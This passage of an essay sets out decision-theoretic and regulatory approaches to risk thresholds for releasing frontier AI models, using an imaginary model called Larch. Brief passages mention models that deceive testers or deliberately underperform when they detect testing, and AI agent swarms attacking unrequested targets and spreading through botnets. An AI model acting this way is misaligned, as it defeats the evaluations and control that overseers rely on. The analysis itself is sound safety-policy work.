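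A critic could answer that companies don't collect all the benefits of their products either. If Larch helps a scientist find a cure, the patients gain far more than the company earns from the scientist's subscription. Holding Larch back harms those patients, and some of that harm is permanent because some of them may die before the cure arrives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If an early release of Larch were worth another $1 billion to its users, society would gain overall, even after accounting for the risk.

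This is a serious objection, but the two incentives are not equally weak. When a model becomes more useful, its developer can usually raise the price or win more customers. When a possible disaster becomes worse, the developer's own loss stops growing once it is bankrupt. Larch's developer would lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. Developers are therefore most tempted to take too much risk with the gravest harms, and much less tempted with everyday harms that they can expect to pay for. People also choose to use Larch, while the victims of a pandemic would have had no say.

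### Unknown probabilities

Sometimes people can't give even a rough range for the odds of a catastrophe. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called this uncertainty, as distinct from risk, where one can measure the probabilities. Under uncertainty, some philosophers favor the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of releasing a dangerous model is a catastrophe, while the worst outcome of holding back a harmless one is usually some lost benefits. By this rule, a company should hold the model back, or at least add stronger safeguards.

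The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you receive $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble seems wiser.

Maximin is one way to make sense of the precautionary principle, which has many versions. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out an activity. Precautionary classification, in which a company treats a model as dangerous unless tests rule this out, resembles the Wingspread version.

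In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how likely it is. They base this duty on the precautionary principle together with the right to life. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires. A duty on states also would not by itself bind a company.

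Sunstein is the best-known critic of strong precaution, though he does not oppose all precaution. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls the strong version "literally paralyzing" because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. The economist Alan Randall and others reply that this is a straw man, because most versions apply only to severe dangers and the harm from acting is seldom equal to the harm from not acting.

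Careful people can disagree about which option is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake and a chemical that might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. Under maximin, people should leave the lake alone, because adding the chemical could lead to the worst possible outcome, a dead lake and sick animals. Under minimax regret, another cautious rule, they should add the chemical, because they would regret losing a lake they could have saved more than they would regret using a chemical that didn't work. AI companies can face a similar choice, since withholding a model might prevent an attack but might also deprive people of a treatment or a means of defense.

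In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein called the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but accepted that it can be attractive in special cases, including some where the probabilities are unknown. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, also limits the rule to cases where the probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the worst outcome is unacceptable, the threat is credible, and the people deciding care relatively little about what they give up by playing safe.

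The last condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein points out in *‘We simply do not know’* that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing huge gains in health, safety and wealth. He notes that earlier writers applied similar reasoning to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that these examples now look badly out of date. This is a very strong objection to a complete ban on advanced AI.

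But a lower threshold falls short of a ban, and might mean a few weeks' delay or a filter that blocks detailed questions about making weapons. Most people would give up little in either case, so Gardiner's condition comes much closer to holding. Sunstein himself concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn, and he accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

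He also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare, which affects how widely the argument applies. Trials with novices give companies some evidence about biological weapons, so there they can do better than assume the worst. They have much less evidence about whether a future model might escape human control.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and stolen weights

The case for a lower threshold is strongest for biological weapons. Suppose Larch helps someone make a contagious pathogen. The company can close that person's account, but the person already has the instructions, and the disease spreads without further help from Larch. The company may not learn that anything has gone wrong until doctors notice the first cases, and by then people on other continents may be infected.

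The precaution also prevents fairly little legitimate use, because few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, though some who do are developing vaccines. The main argument against it is that an attack may still be unlikely, since an attacker also needs materials, equipment and the will to kill.

Suppose a criminal uses Larch to hack a chain of shops. Larch runs on its developer's servers and the criminal needs it at every stage of the attack, so the developer can look for suspicious activity, close the account and, as a last resort, switch Larch off. The shops can restore their files from backups and fix the flaw the criminal used. Most attacks like this are small and the victims can recover, so developers can learn from the early ones, and Howell's acceptance of some harm is easier to defend. Holding Larch back would also deprive the shops of a tool for finding the flaw first.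 For ordinary cybercrime, close monitoring and a quick response may do more good than a lower threshold for release.

Some cyberattacks are much worse. Switching Larch off can't bring back patients who died because a hospital lost power, and malicious software can keep spreading after Larch is off. Amodei fears a repeat of an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. He worries that, within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast and may well be wrong. But if agents could keep running on hijacked machines, their developer could no longer count on being able to switch them off, and the case for a lower threshold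 would be closer to the one for biological weapons.

If someone steals Larch's weights, its developer can't shut down the stolen copy. The thief can run it on other computers, where the developer can't monitor conversations or close accounts, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The theft itself doesn't injure anyone, and few groups could steal a well-protected model. But the developer can't get the weights back, and it loses most of its power to stop later misuse.

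A lower threshold for release does little to prevent theft, because thieves can take a model's weights as soon as they exist, perhaps months before any customer uses the model. The developer instead needs a lower threshold for strengthening security. It has to start early because it can't rebuild its computer systems in a few weeks. Better server protection affects users little, since it doesn't block their questions, though it may slow down the company's own researchers.

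Automated AI research and loss of control can also begin inside the company, before any release. Tests for these risks are especially weak, because a model that can evade human oversight may also be able to deceive its testers. There is also no record of past disasters from which to estimate the odds. Both problems are reasons for a low threshold. But if a company slows its research when a model crosses that threshold, it also delays the results of that research, including better safeguards. It loses much less if it first increases monitoring and halts the research only later.

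## How should false alarms be weighed against missed dangers?

False alarms and missed dangers are rarely equally bad. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, provides a simple way to set a threshold for holding a model back based on how bad each error is.

### The break-even point

Let L be the loss from a miss, D the cost of a false alarm, and p the probability that the model is dangerous. If the company releases the model, it suffers the loss only if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost (the average over many such decisions) is p × L. If it holds the model back, it pays for a false alarm only if the model is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × D. Holding back is the cheaper choice when

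p × L > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (D + L).

Suppose that a false alarm over Larch, the imaginary model from earlier sections, would cause a loss of 1 unit and a miss would cause a loss of 200. These numbers are invented, as are all the losses and probabilities for AI models below. Holding Larch back has the lower expected loss if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If that chance is 2%, the expected loss is 4 units from releasing Larch and 0.98 from holding it back. The company should therefore hold Larch back even though it is 98% sure that the model is harmless.

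Doctors have used the same rule since the 1970s, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile. *The threshold model revisited* describes their answer as the probability at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) stress in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* that both harms in the rule are differences. The harm of failing to treat a sick patient is how much worse off the patient is than with treatment, so a missed diagnosis does little harm if no treatment works.

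The same applies to L. If thieves have already copied Larch's weights, holding it back prevents less harm, so L is smaller. D should include the good the model would have done in the meantime, because a lost benefit is also a harm, as Kaivanto and Steel (2019) point out in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*. If holding Larch back delayed useful medical research, and D were 10 instead of 1, the break-even point would rise to 4.8%.

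### Safeguards as a third choice

Most companies can also release a model with safeguards. Suppose that filters and access limits for Larch cause a loss of 0.1, mainly from blocked requests, and prevent 90% of the loss of 200 if the model is dangerous. The expected loss is then 0.1 + 20p, because a tenth of the 200 remains.

| Probability of danger | Plain release | Release with safeguards | Hold back | Cheapest choice |
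|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.00 | Plain release |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | Safeguards |
| 2% | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.98 | Safeguards |
| 10% | 20.00 | 2.10 | 0.90 | Hold back |

Releasing Larch as it is and releasing it with safeguards have the same expected loss when 200p = 0.1 + 20p, a probability of about 0.06%. Adding safeguards and holding it back have the same expected loss when 0.1 + 20p = 1 − p, a probability of about 4.3%. So the company should release Larch as it is below 0.06%, add safeguards between 0.06% and 4.3%, and hold it back above that.

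When the company could only release Larch or hold it back, the threshold for holding it back was a 0.5% probability of harm. With safeguards available, the company should start taking precautions at about a ninth of that threshold, but a full halt is justified only at almost nine times that threshold. The safeguards waste little if the alarm is false, so weak evidence is enough to justify them. A halt sacrifices far more, and once the safeguards are in place, it can prevent only the remaining tenth of the loss.

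Doctors reason in much the same way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat a patient for malaria even when the disease is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. But they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before giving the patient toxic chemotherapy.

The case for holding Larch back depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they removed 99% of the loss, the company could release Larch with safeguards until the probability of danger reached 30%. If they removed only half, it would have to hold the model back at about 0.9%. The lower threshold, at which the company should add safeguards, barely changes in either case. A company that overrates its safeguards will therefore still add them at about the right time, but it will release models that it should have held back.

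Another middle course is to give defenders access to a frontier model before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares this with releasing to everyone at once, using a game-theoretic model of attackers and defenders. For each step in a series of models from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, early access for defenders did better in 80% to 95% of the simulated cases. It did so most often for the last step, where the best head start was typically 12 rounds of the game. A head start is useful against cyberattacks because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. It would help less against a new pathogen, because nobody can vaccinate a population in a few weeks.

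### From a test score to a decision

Applying the rule requires a probability, but testers usually have only a score, which is indirect evidence. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, testers can't see whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Some harmless models will do well on such a test, and some dangerous ones will do badly.

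Signal detection theory deals with this kind of overlap. Engineers developed it for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it. Suppose the scores of safe models follow a bell curve centered on 0, and those of dangerous models follow one centered on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of each group's scores lie within 1 point of its center. Suppose also that 5% of new models are dangerous. The company picks a cutoff and holds back every model that scores above it.

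Going back to two choices, with a miss costing 200 and a false alarm costing 1, the expected cost per model is

0.05 × 200 × (share of dangerous models missed) + 0.95 × 1 × (share of safe models held back).

| Cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Safe models held back | Expected cost per model | How many times worse a miss must be for this cutoff to be best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 2.6 |
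| 1 | 16% | 16% | 1.7 | 19 |
| 0 | 2.3% | 50% | 0.70 | 140 |
| −1 | 0.1% | 84% | 0.81 | 1,040 |

Of the four cutoffs, 0 does the least total harm. Suppose a company tests 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. Lowering the cutoff from 1 to 0 causes 324 more false alarms but prevents about seven misses, which together would be as harmful as nearly 1,400 false alarms. Lowering it again to −1 causes another 324 false alarms but, because the company has already caught nearly all the dangerous models, prevents only one more miss, which would be as harmful as about 200 false alarms.

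The best cutoff is about −0.2, where the expected loss is 0.69. A model with that score has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, which is the break-even point from before, so the cutoff applies the same rule to scores instead of probabilities.

The last column of the table shows how many times worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify each cutoff. Kaivanto and Steel call working backward from a cutoff in this way reverse engineering. A company that used a cutoff of 2 would be acting as if a miss were only 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, which few people would defend if the miss were a pandemic. Kaivanto and Steel add that this ratio may not be why anyone chose the cutoff, because people also choose cutoffs out of habit or convenience. Still, anyone who knew a company's cutoff, how accurate its test was and roughly how many models were dangerous could ask the company to defend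 the ratio its cutoff implies.

Koessler and colleagues treat the expected ratio of misses to false alarms as one of three trade-offs in setting a risk threshold. They sensibly want a wider margin of safety when the harm is larger and harder to reverse, but the overall ratio can be a misleading target. At a cutoff of 0, the company has more than 400 false alarms for every miss. A slightly lower cutoff would still be better, even though a miss is only 200 times as bad as a false alarm. The company should keep lowering the cutoff until preventing one more miss takes 200 extra false alarms.

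### Why most alarms are false

At a cutoff of 0, the company holds back 49 of the 50 dangerous models and 475 of the 950 safe ones, so only about one in eleven of the models it holds back is dangerous. The cutoff is still worth it, because those 49 models would have caused losses of about 9,800, compared with losses of 475 from the false alarms. The test also allows the company to release more safe models. Without it, every model would have a 5% chance of being dangerous, well above the break-even point, and the company would have to hold back all 1,000.

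Most alarms are false because most models are safe. Even a fairly accurate test produces many false alarms when it covers many harmless cases. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives an example from HIV screening. At a company where about 0.3% of employees carried the virus, six out of seven employees who tested positive on both a screening test and a follow-up test would not be infected.

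Swets and colleagues also describe what happens when alarms become too frequent. Cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that even a moderately strict trigger for detecting them can produce more false alarms than an airline can handle, although weighing lives against dollars seems to favor a very sensitive trigger. US aviation officials once ordered a shutdown of collision-warning devices on airliners because the devices distracted pilots and air traffic controllers. Officials have also asked whether pilots will keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 is real.

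One in eleven is better than that, but if staff do start to ignore alarms, the harm from a false alarm rises above 1, because it also makes the next real alarm less useful.

The share of dangerous cases, known as the **base rate**, also affects where the cutoff should be. Kaivanto and Steel compare tuberculosis testing in places with different rates of disease, assuming the same test and costs everywhere. In the United States, where they put the rate at 0.05%, the best cutoff wrongly flags 1.6% of healthy people. In Zambia's Lusaka province, where 0.87% of people had the disease, the best cutoff wrongly flags 78% of healthy people. In the AI example, if only 0.5% of models were dangerous, the best cutoff would rise from about −0.2 to 1.

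This is difficult for AI companies because nobody knows the base rate. It probably also rises as models become more capable, in which case a company should lower its cutoff with each generation, even if its test and the consequences of each kind of error stay the same. HIV testing shows the risk of leaving a cutoff unchanged. Swets and colleagues report that manufacturers set the cutoffs for HIV tests when laboratories used them to screen donated blood, and didn't change them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Telling a healthy person that they may have HIV is a much worse mistake than throwing away good blood.

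### Improving the test

Moving the cutoff only trades one kind of error for the other. In Swets and colleagues' illustration of breast cancer screening, doctors who investigate when the chance of cancer is above 5% find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of every 100 healthy women. If they lower the cutoff to 2%, they find 95 but wrongly flag 50.

A better test can reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose testers improve the test so that dangerous models score 3 on average instead of 2. The best cutoff is then about 0.7. At that cutoff, the company misses 1.1% of dangerous models and holds back 24% of safe ones, compared with 2.3% and 50% on the old test with a cutoff of 0. About one alarm in six on the new test is real. The expected loss per model falls from 0.69 to 0.34, so the improvement is worth up to 0.35 per model to the company, about a third of the loss from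 a false alarm.

Kaivanto and Steel show that improving a very weak test can increase one kind of error. If dangerous models scored 1 on average, the company could hardly tell them from safe ones. Its best policy would be to hold back 97% of safe models, and it would miss 0.2% of dangerous ones. If that average rose to 2, the company could release far more safe models, but it would miss 1.5% of dangerous ones. The improvement is still worthwhile because the total loss falls from 0.94 to 0.69.

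People can easily mistake a stricter cutoff for a better test. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) applied signal detection to how 13 language models respond to safe and unsafe requests. The study varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, and counted refusing an unsafe request as a success and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

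The prompts mainly changed how willing the models were to refuse. All 13 refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritize direct answers. Clearer instructions also made them refuse more, but did not reliably make them better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The models differed widely in that ability. The evidence is thinner for the three proprietary models, which faced only 28 to 30 requests each. But a company that makes a chatbot more cautious by rewriting its instructions has probably lowered the chatbot's threshold for refusing, and should expect it to refuse more safe requests.

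Making a test longer may also help less than making it better at telling dangerous models from acceptable ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, in which a model produces nothing harmful, should lower the estimated chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose again that Larch has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing and the company needs to bring this below 0.5%. If a dangerous model would produce something harmful on one prompt in 100 and an acceptable one on one in 200, the company would need about 470 clean prompts by Kaur's formula. If harmful answers are ten times rarer in both kinds of model, it would need about 4,700.

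Suppose a team of skilled attackers can get harmful answers out of 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Two failed attempts would be enough to clear Larch. A team that succeeds against 90% of both kinds would provide no evidence. All these figures assume that each attempt is independent. As Kaur points out, a model that detects when it is being tested may deliberately underperform, so thousands of clean answers could all have the same cause.

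A company can also make better use of its existing test by setting two or three cutoffs, each leading to a different action, an approach Swets and colleagues describe. Law schools do this when they admit applicants above one score almost automatically, reject those below another, and look closely at everyone in between.

With the original test and the safeguards described earlier, the company would release models that score below about −1.3 without safeguards, release those that score between about −1.3 and 0.9 with safeguards, and hold back the rest. It would then hold back 18% of safe models instead of 57%, and its expected cost would fall from 0.69 to 0.38. This gain is nearly as large as the better test's, as long as the safeguards remove 90% of the loss.

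### Unknown and unlimited losses

So far L has been 200, but nobody knows the true figure for an AI catastrophe. If someone regards human extinction as infinitely bad, L is infinite and the break-even point falls to zero. The company would then have to hold back every model forever, since no test can bring the probability of danger to exactly zero. The same person might think that losing everything advanced AI could achieve is also infinitely bad, and then the rule gives no answer. The rule works only with finite losses, which is another reason to count only credible threats.

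A large but uncertain loss is easier to handle, because the rule depends on the average loss. Suppose L is equally likely to be 20 or 2,000. The average is 1,010, so the break-even point is about 0.1%. Averaging the break-even points for the two losses, 4.8% and 0.05%, would wrongly give about 2.4%. When people disagree about how bad a disaster would be, the higher estimates should therefore count for much more than a simple compromise would suggest.

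When nobody can put a number on the costs, Nixon and colleagues apply the rule in reverse and ask how much worse a miss would have to be than a false alarm to justify acting. Their example is a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has a 6% chance of developing an infection with symptoms. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily (0.94 / 0.06). They judge that it would not be, and recommend waiting.

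If experts gave Larch a 1% chance of being dangerous, the same calculation would give 99. People who disagree about how bad an engineered pandemic would be might easily agree that it would be more than 99 times as bad as a three-month delay, and that a moderately damaging cyberattack would not be.

Choosing a test is harder when it is unclear how much harm each kind of error would do, because one test may be better at a strict cutoff and another at a lenient one. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) distinguishes decisions with a fixed, known cutoff from those where the cutoff is uncertain or varies, and matches each to different measures of performance. An AI company usually faces an uncertain or varying cutoff, so it should check how a test performs across the range of plausible cutoffs.

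If L is ten times larger, the rule's break-even point is about ten times lower. Some people would lower it further for the largest disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear limit under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Such a limit treats one disaster with 1,000 deaths as worse than 100 accidents with ten deaths each. The simple rule can reflect that view only if L also counts harms other than deaths, such as the collapse of hospitals or governments.

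### Whose costs, and how many releases?

The rule adds up losses regardless of who bears them. In the earlier example of Larch's early release, the developer could lose no more than the company was worth. If it counted only its own losses, it would hold Larch back when the chance of disaster was above 0.2%. Counting everyone's losses lowers this break-even point to 0.02%, and counting users' gains as well raises it to 0.12%.

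Kaivanto and Steel raise the same issue in medicine, where a cutoff might reflect the interests of the patient, the clinic or the insurer. Arithmetic can't determine whose interests should count.

Companies also make this decision repeatedly. If a company releases 20 models, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%. If society could recover each time, repetition would not change the rule, because the benefits of the releases would add up too. But if one disaster could end the whole series, L for each release has to include everything that would have come afterward, so the break-even point should be lower.

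Koessler and colleagues also argue that the shorter the period a limit covers, the stricter it should be, because each period contributes only a fraction of the total risk. To keep the combined risk of 20 releases below 0.5%, a company would have to keep the risk from each one below about 0.025%. This calculation assumes that the company's mistakes are independent, but if its test overlooks a dangerous ability in one model, it will probably overlook the same ability in the next.

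False alarms can accumulate too. The loss of 1 from holding Larch back was based on a delay of a few months. If Larch's successor also scores above the cutoff, and so does the model after that, the company may never release anything, and the loss is then everything those models could have done. The loss stays small only if the company uses the delay to build a more accurate test or stronger safeguards, so that it can eventually release the harmless models it has held back.

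## How low is low enough?

The break-even rule compares the harm from two mistakes. Regulators of dangerous industries more often set a limit on the yearly risk of death and require operators to stay below it. An AI developer could adopt such a limit, but these limits differ enormously between countries, and some of the reasoning behind them doesn't apply to AI.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

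US aviation limits catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight-hours, or one in 114,155 years of continuous flight, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). No manufacturer can test an aircraft for that long, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. An aircraft can therefore meet a very strict limit even if its parts are only fairly reliable.

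According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.

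Suppose that 1,000 people living near a plant each face a yearly risk of one in 100,000, which is between the limits. A new valve would halve the risk and so save one life every 200 years on average. If the regulator values a life at $10 million, the valve is worth $50,000 a year. The operator would have to install it if it cost $60,000 a year, but could refuse if it cost $5 million a year. At $300,000 the answer is unclear. Critics complain that the rule is vague and can encourage too much caution. The rule's advantage is that an operator just below the upper limit still has to look for cheap improvements.

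In 2008, Berg found in *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making* that most countries treated their numerical risk limits as targets rather than strict rules, though the UK and the Netherlands required operators to demonstrate compliance. For AI, Koessler and colleagues also prefer something close to a target. Until risk estimates become more reliable, they want limits to inform decisions about models but not determine them.

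### Stricter limits for larger accidents

A limit on each person's risk doesn't account for how many people die at once, so many regulators also limit **societal risk**, the yearly chance of an accident that kills at least a certain number of people.

The Dutch nuclear rule mentioned earlier sets this limit at 10⁻⁵/N² a year for accidents that kill 10N people. The limit is therefore one in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths (N = 1) and one in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths (N = 100). The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but has to be 10,000 times rarer. A plant exactly at the limit would cause an average of one death every 10,000 years from the smaller accident and one every million years from the larger.

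A US standard for sites that handle liquefied natural gas is less strict about large accidents. Under that standard, an accident that kills 100 times as many people has to be only 100 times rarer, so both sizes of accident may cause the same average number of deaths. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey by Ehrhart and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, gives the formulas behind these yearly limits:

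| Rule | Unacceptable above, for 10 or more deaths | Unacceptable above, for 1,000 or more deaths | Negligible below, for 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| US standard, natural gas sites | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Belgium, hazardous sites | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | No separate level |
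| Netherlands, hazardous sites | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | No separate level |
| Switzerland, hazardous sites and road tunnels | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |

Koessler and colleagues, citing this survey, report that acceptable limits for 1,000 deaths range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year, a factor of 100,000. The survey's formulas give slightly different ranges, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ for unacceptable risks and 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹¹ for negligible ones. The UK transport rule treats some risks as negligible even though they are nearly 100 times Switzerland's threshold for unacceptable risk.

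Some of this gap comes from what each rule covers. The UK rule applies to a whole community near a road, railway or port, while the Swiss rule applies to a single site or to 100 meters of tunnel. A 10-kilometer tunnel has 100 such sections, so the whole tunnel could carry a risk of one in 10 million without any section breaking the limit. For this reason, the Federal Railroad Administration report recommends judging an entire rail route at once. A limit on each AI model would have the same weakness, because the combined risk of many models could exceed the limit even if each model met it.

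Nobody designed these rules for pandemics. The Dutch formula, extended to a million deaths, gives a limit of one in a million billion a year. The US gas formula gives one in a billion, a million times higher. Hong Kong and Belgium don't allow any risk of an accident with more than 1,000 deaths. An AI company that took such a rule literally could never release anything, and neither could one that regarded a catastrophe as infinitely bad.

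Other countries avoid these calculations by requiring a minimum distance between a hazardous site and its neighbors. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* describes one such system, which leaves out the largest accidents, such as the collapse of a tank. Such a system would be useless for AI, since people can use a model from anywhere and the largest accidents are the main concern.

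### Three ways of choosing a level

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set limits by looking at the risks people already accept, copying other industries, or weighing costs against benefits.

**Risks people already accept.** Traveling by road carries a yearly risk of death of about one in 13,000, according to figures in the Federal Railroad Administration report. Most people accept this risk, but they choose to travel and benefit from it. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from risks others impose on them. By that measure, an imposed risk should be no more than about one in 13 million a year.

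The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reached a less strict figure by comparing reactors with everyday accidents, which killed about one American in 2,000 each year when it set its policy in 1983. It decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to that risk, or one in 2 million a year.

People can use the record of road deaths to judge whether road travel is worth the risk. AI catastrophes have no comparable record. Murray and colleagues note that biological weapons are a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks at least shows that the risk can't be very high. But even 50 years without an attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly risk had been below about 6%. Every limit in the table is far lower than that. Past safety is also weak evidence of what attackers could do with a new model.

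Risk estimates are uncertain even for laboratories, which people have studied for decades. Raman and colleagues describe a study in which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidental laboratory releases could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, a 23-fold range. Other experts strongly disputed the assumptions behind both figures.

Most regulators have chosen limits by copying other industries, so many now use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. That limit is sensible for a nuclear plant. If 10,000 people live nearby, it allows an average of one death a century.

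An AI model could endanger everyone. In a world of about 8 billion people, limiting each person's risk of death to one in a million per year would allow an average of 8,000 deaths a year. A model with a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of killing 8 million people would also meet that limit. So a limit that looks strict for a person living near a reactor would be very lax for AI, and a company that copied it would need a separate limit on societal risk.

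Aviation's limit has a different problem because it relies on parts failing at random, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest point and can try again after failing. Wording that gets past one AI filter may also get past the backup, in which case the company can't multiply the two failure rates to find the chance of both failing, as an engineer does with independent hydraulic systems. Raman and colleagues note that US aviation regulators try to prevent misuse by concentrating on hazards involving access control and staff screening.

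Koessler and colleagues think weighing costs against benefits may be necessary for AI because no other industry offers comparable benefits. Few regulators have used this method systematically, but maritime regulators have. They used aviation companies' revenues as a measure of benefit to calculate how much good an activity must do to justify one death, then applied that ratio to shipping.

Revenue is a poor measure of AI's value because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. The benefits are also spread over too many activities to list.

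The Federal Railroad Administration report objects to using cost-benefit analysis for hazardous cargo because it requires putting a price on human life, and because a change in the economy could make a previously approved activity unacceptable. One answer is to use cost-benefit analysis only below a fixed ceiling on risk. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an engineering textbook, describes a similar approach in which regulators limit both each person's risk and the risk of large accidents, and weigh the cost of further protection against its benefits. For AI, a ceiling would stop a company from using large expected benefits to justify risks above it.

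### From a risk limit to a safeguard

Suppose that 100 hostile groups would like to carry out a biological attack, and that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year. Without Larch, an attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time. With Larch and no safeguards, it succeeds 1% of the time. The risk that Larch adds is

100 × 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.009 successful attacks a year,

or about one every 111 years.

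Now suppose the developer will accept an added risk of at most 0.0001 a year. That is about 1.1% of 0.009, so the safeguards have to remove about 99% of the added risk. The baseline is a world without Larch, and a different baseline would change the answer.

The result depends heavily on how likely each group is to try an attack. If each had a 10% chance of trying, the safeguards would have to remove 99.9% of the added risk, letting through at most one in 900 of the extra attacks. If the chance were 0.1%, they would have to remove only 89%, letting through up to one in nine. A tenfold change in the number of groups would have the same effect as a tenfold change in that chance. A company has little information about either figure. Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have intelligence about malicious groups, while companies know more about what their models can do.

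The choice of limit can matter even more. If every successful attack killed at least 1,000 people, a limit of 0.0001 would match the UK rule for transporting dangerous goods. The safeguards would have to prevent all but one in 9,000 of the extra attacks under the US gas standard, and all but one in 9 million under the Dutch rule.

Testers could not confirm that safeguards are this good. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one attack in 90 gets through, they would need about 270 realistic, independent attempts with no successes. For one in 9 million, they would need about 27 million such attempts.

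A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests can remove much less than 99% of the risk. If a group can try 100 times, and each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, the group has a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. To keep that chance near 1%, the filter would have to block about 99.99% of requests. Alternatively, the company could detect the attempts and close the group's accounts before the group has tried many times.

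In early 2025, Raman and colleagues judged that nearly all safeguards were inadequate or unreliable. They recommended setting some thresholds without taking safeguards into account, especially for models whose weights anyone can download.

If Larch had no safeguards, the same calculation would give its capability threshold. The added risk would reach 0.0001 if Larch raised the chance of success by 0.01 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.11%. A trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to detect such a small difference reliably. The developer therefore has to use a more practical test, such as whether Larch helps novices complete one difficult step, and then estimate what the result means for a whole attack.

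That estimate is also hard to make. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that biological data are uncertain and laboratory work relies partly on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. A novice who follows Larch's written instructions correctly might still fail in the lab.

### Numbers proposed for AI

Few people have proposed numerical risk thresholds for AI. Raman and colleagues recommend treating a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's chance of success with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon by at least 25 percentage points. They apply the same threshold to increases in the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan. If testers compare novices with experts instead, the risk is intolerable when the model takes novices at least halfway to expert level and the gain is at least 10 points.

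In the earlier trial of Larch, 35% of the novices with the model succeeded, compared with 20% of those without it. That 15-point difference would put Larch below the 25-point line. But Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer might use the upper end of the confidence interval instead of the observed difference. With only 20 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about −12 to 42 points. Its upper end is above 25, so they would want the company to run a larger trial before concluding that Larch was below the line.

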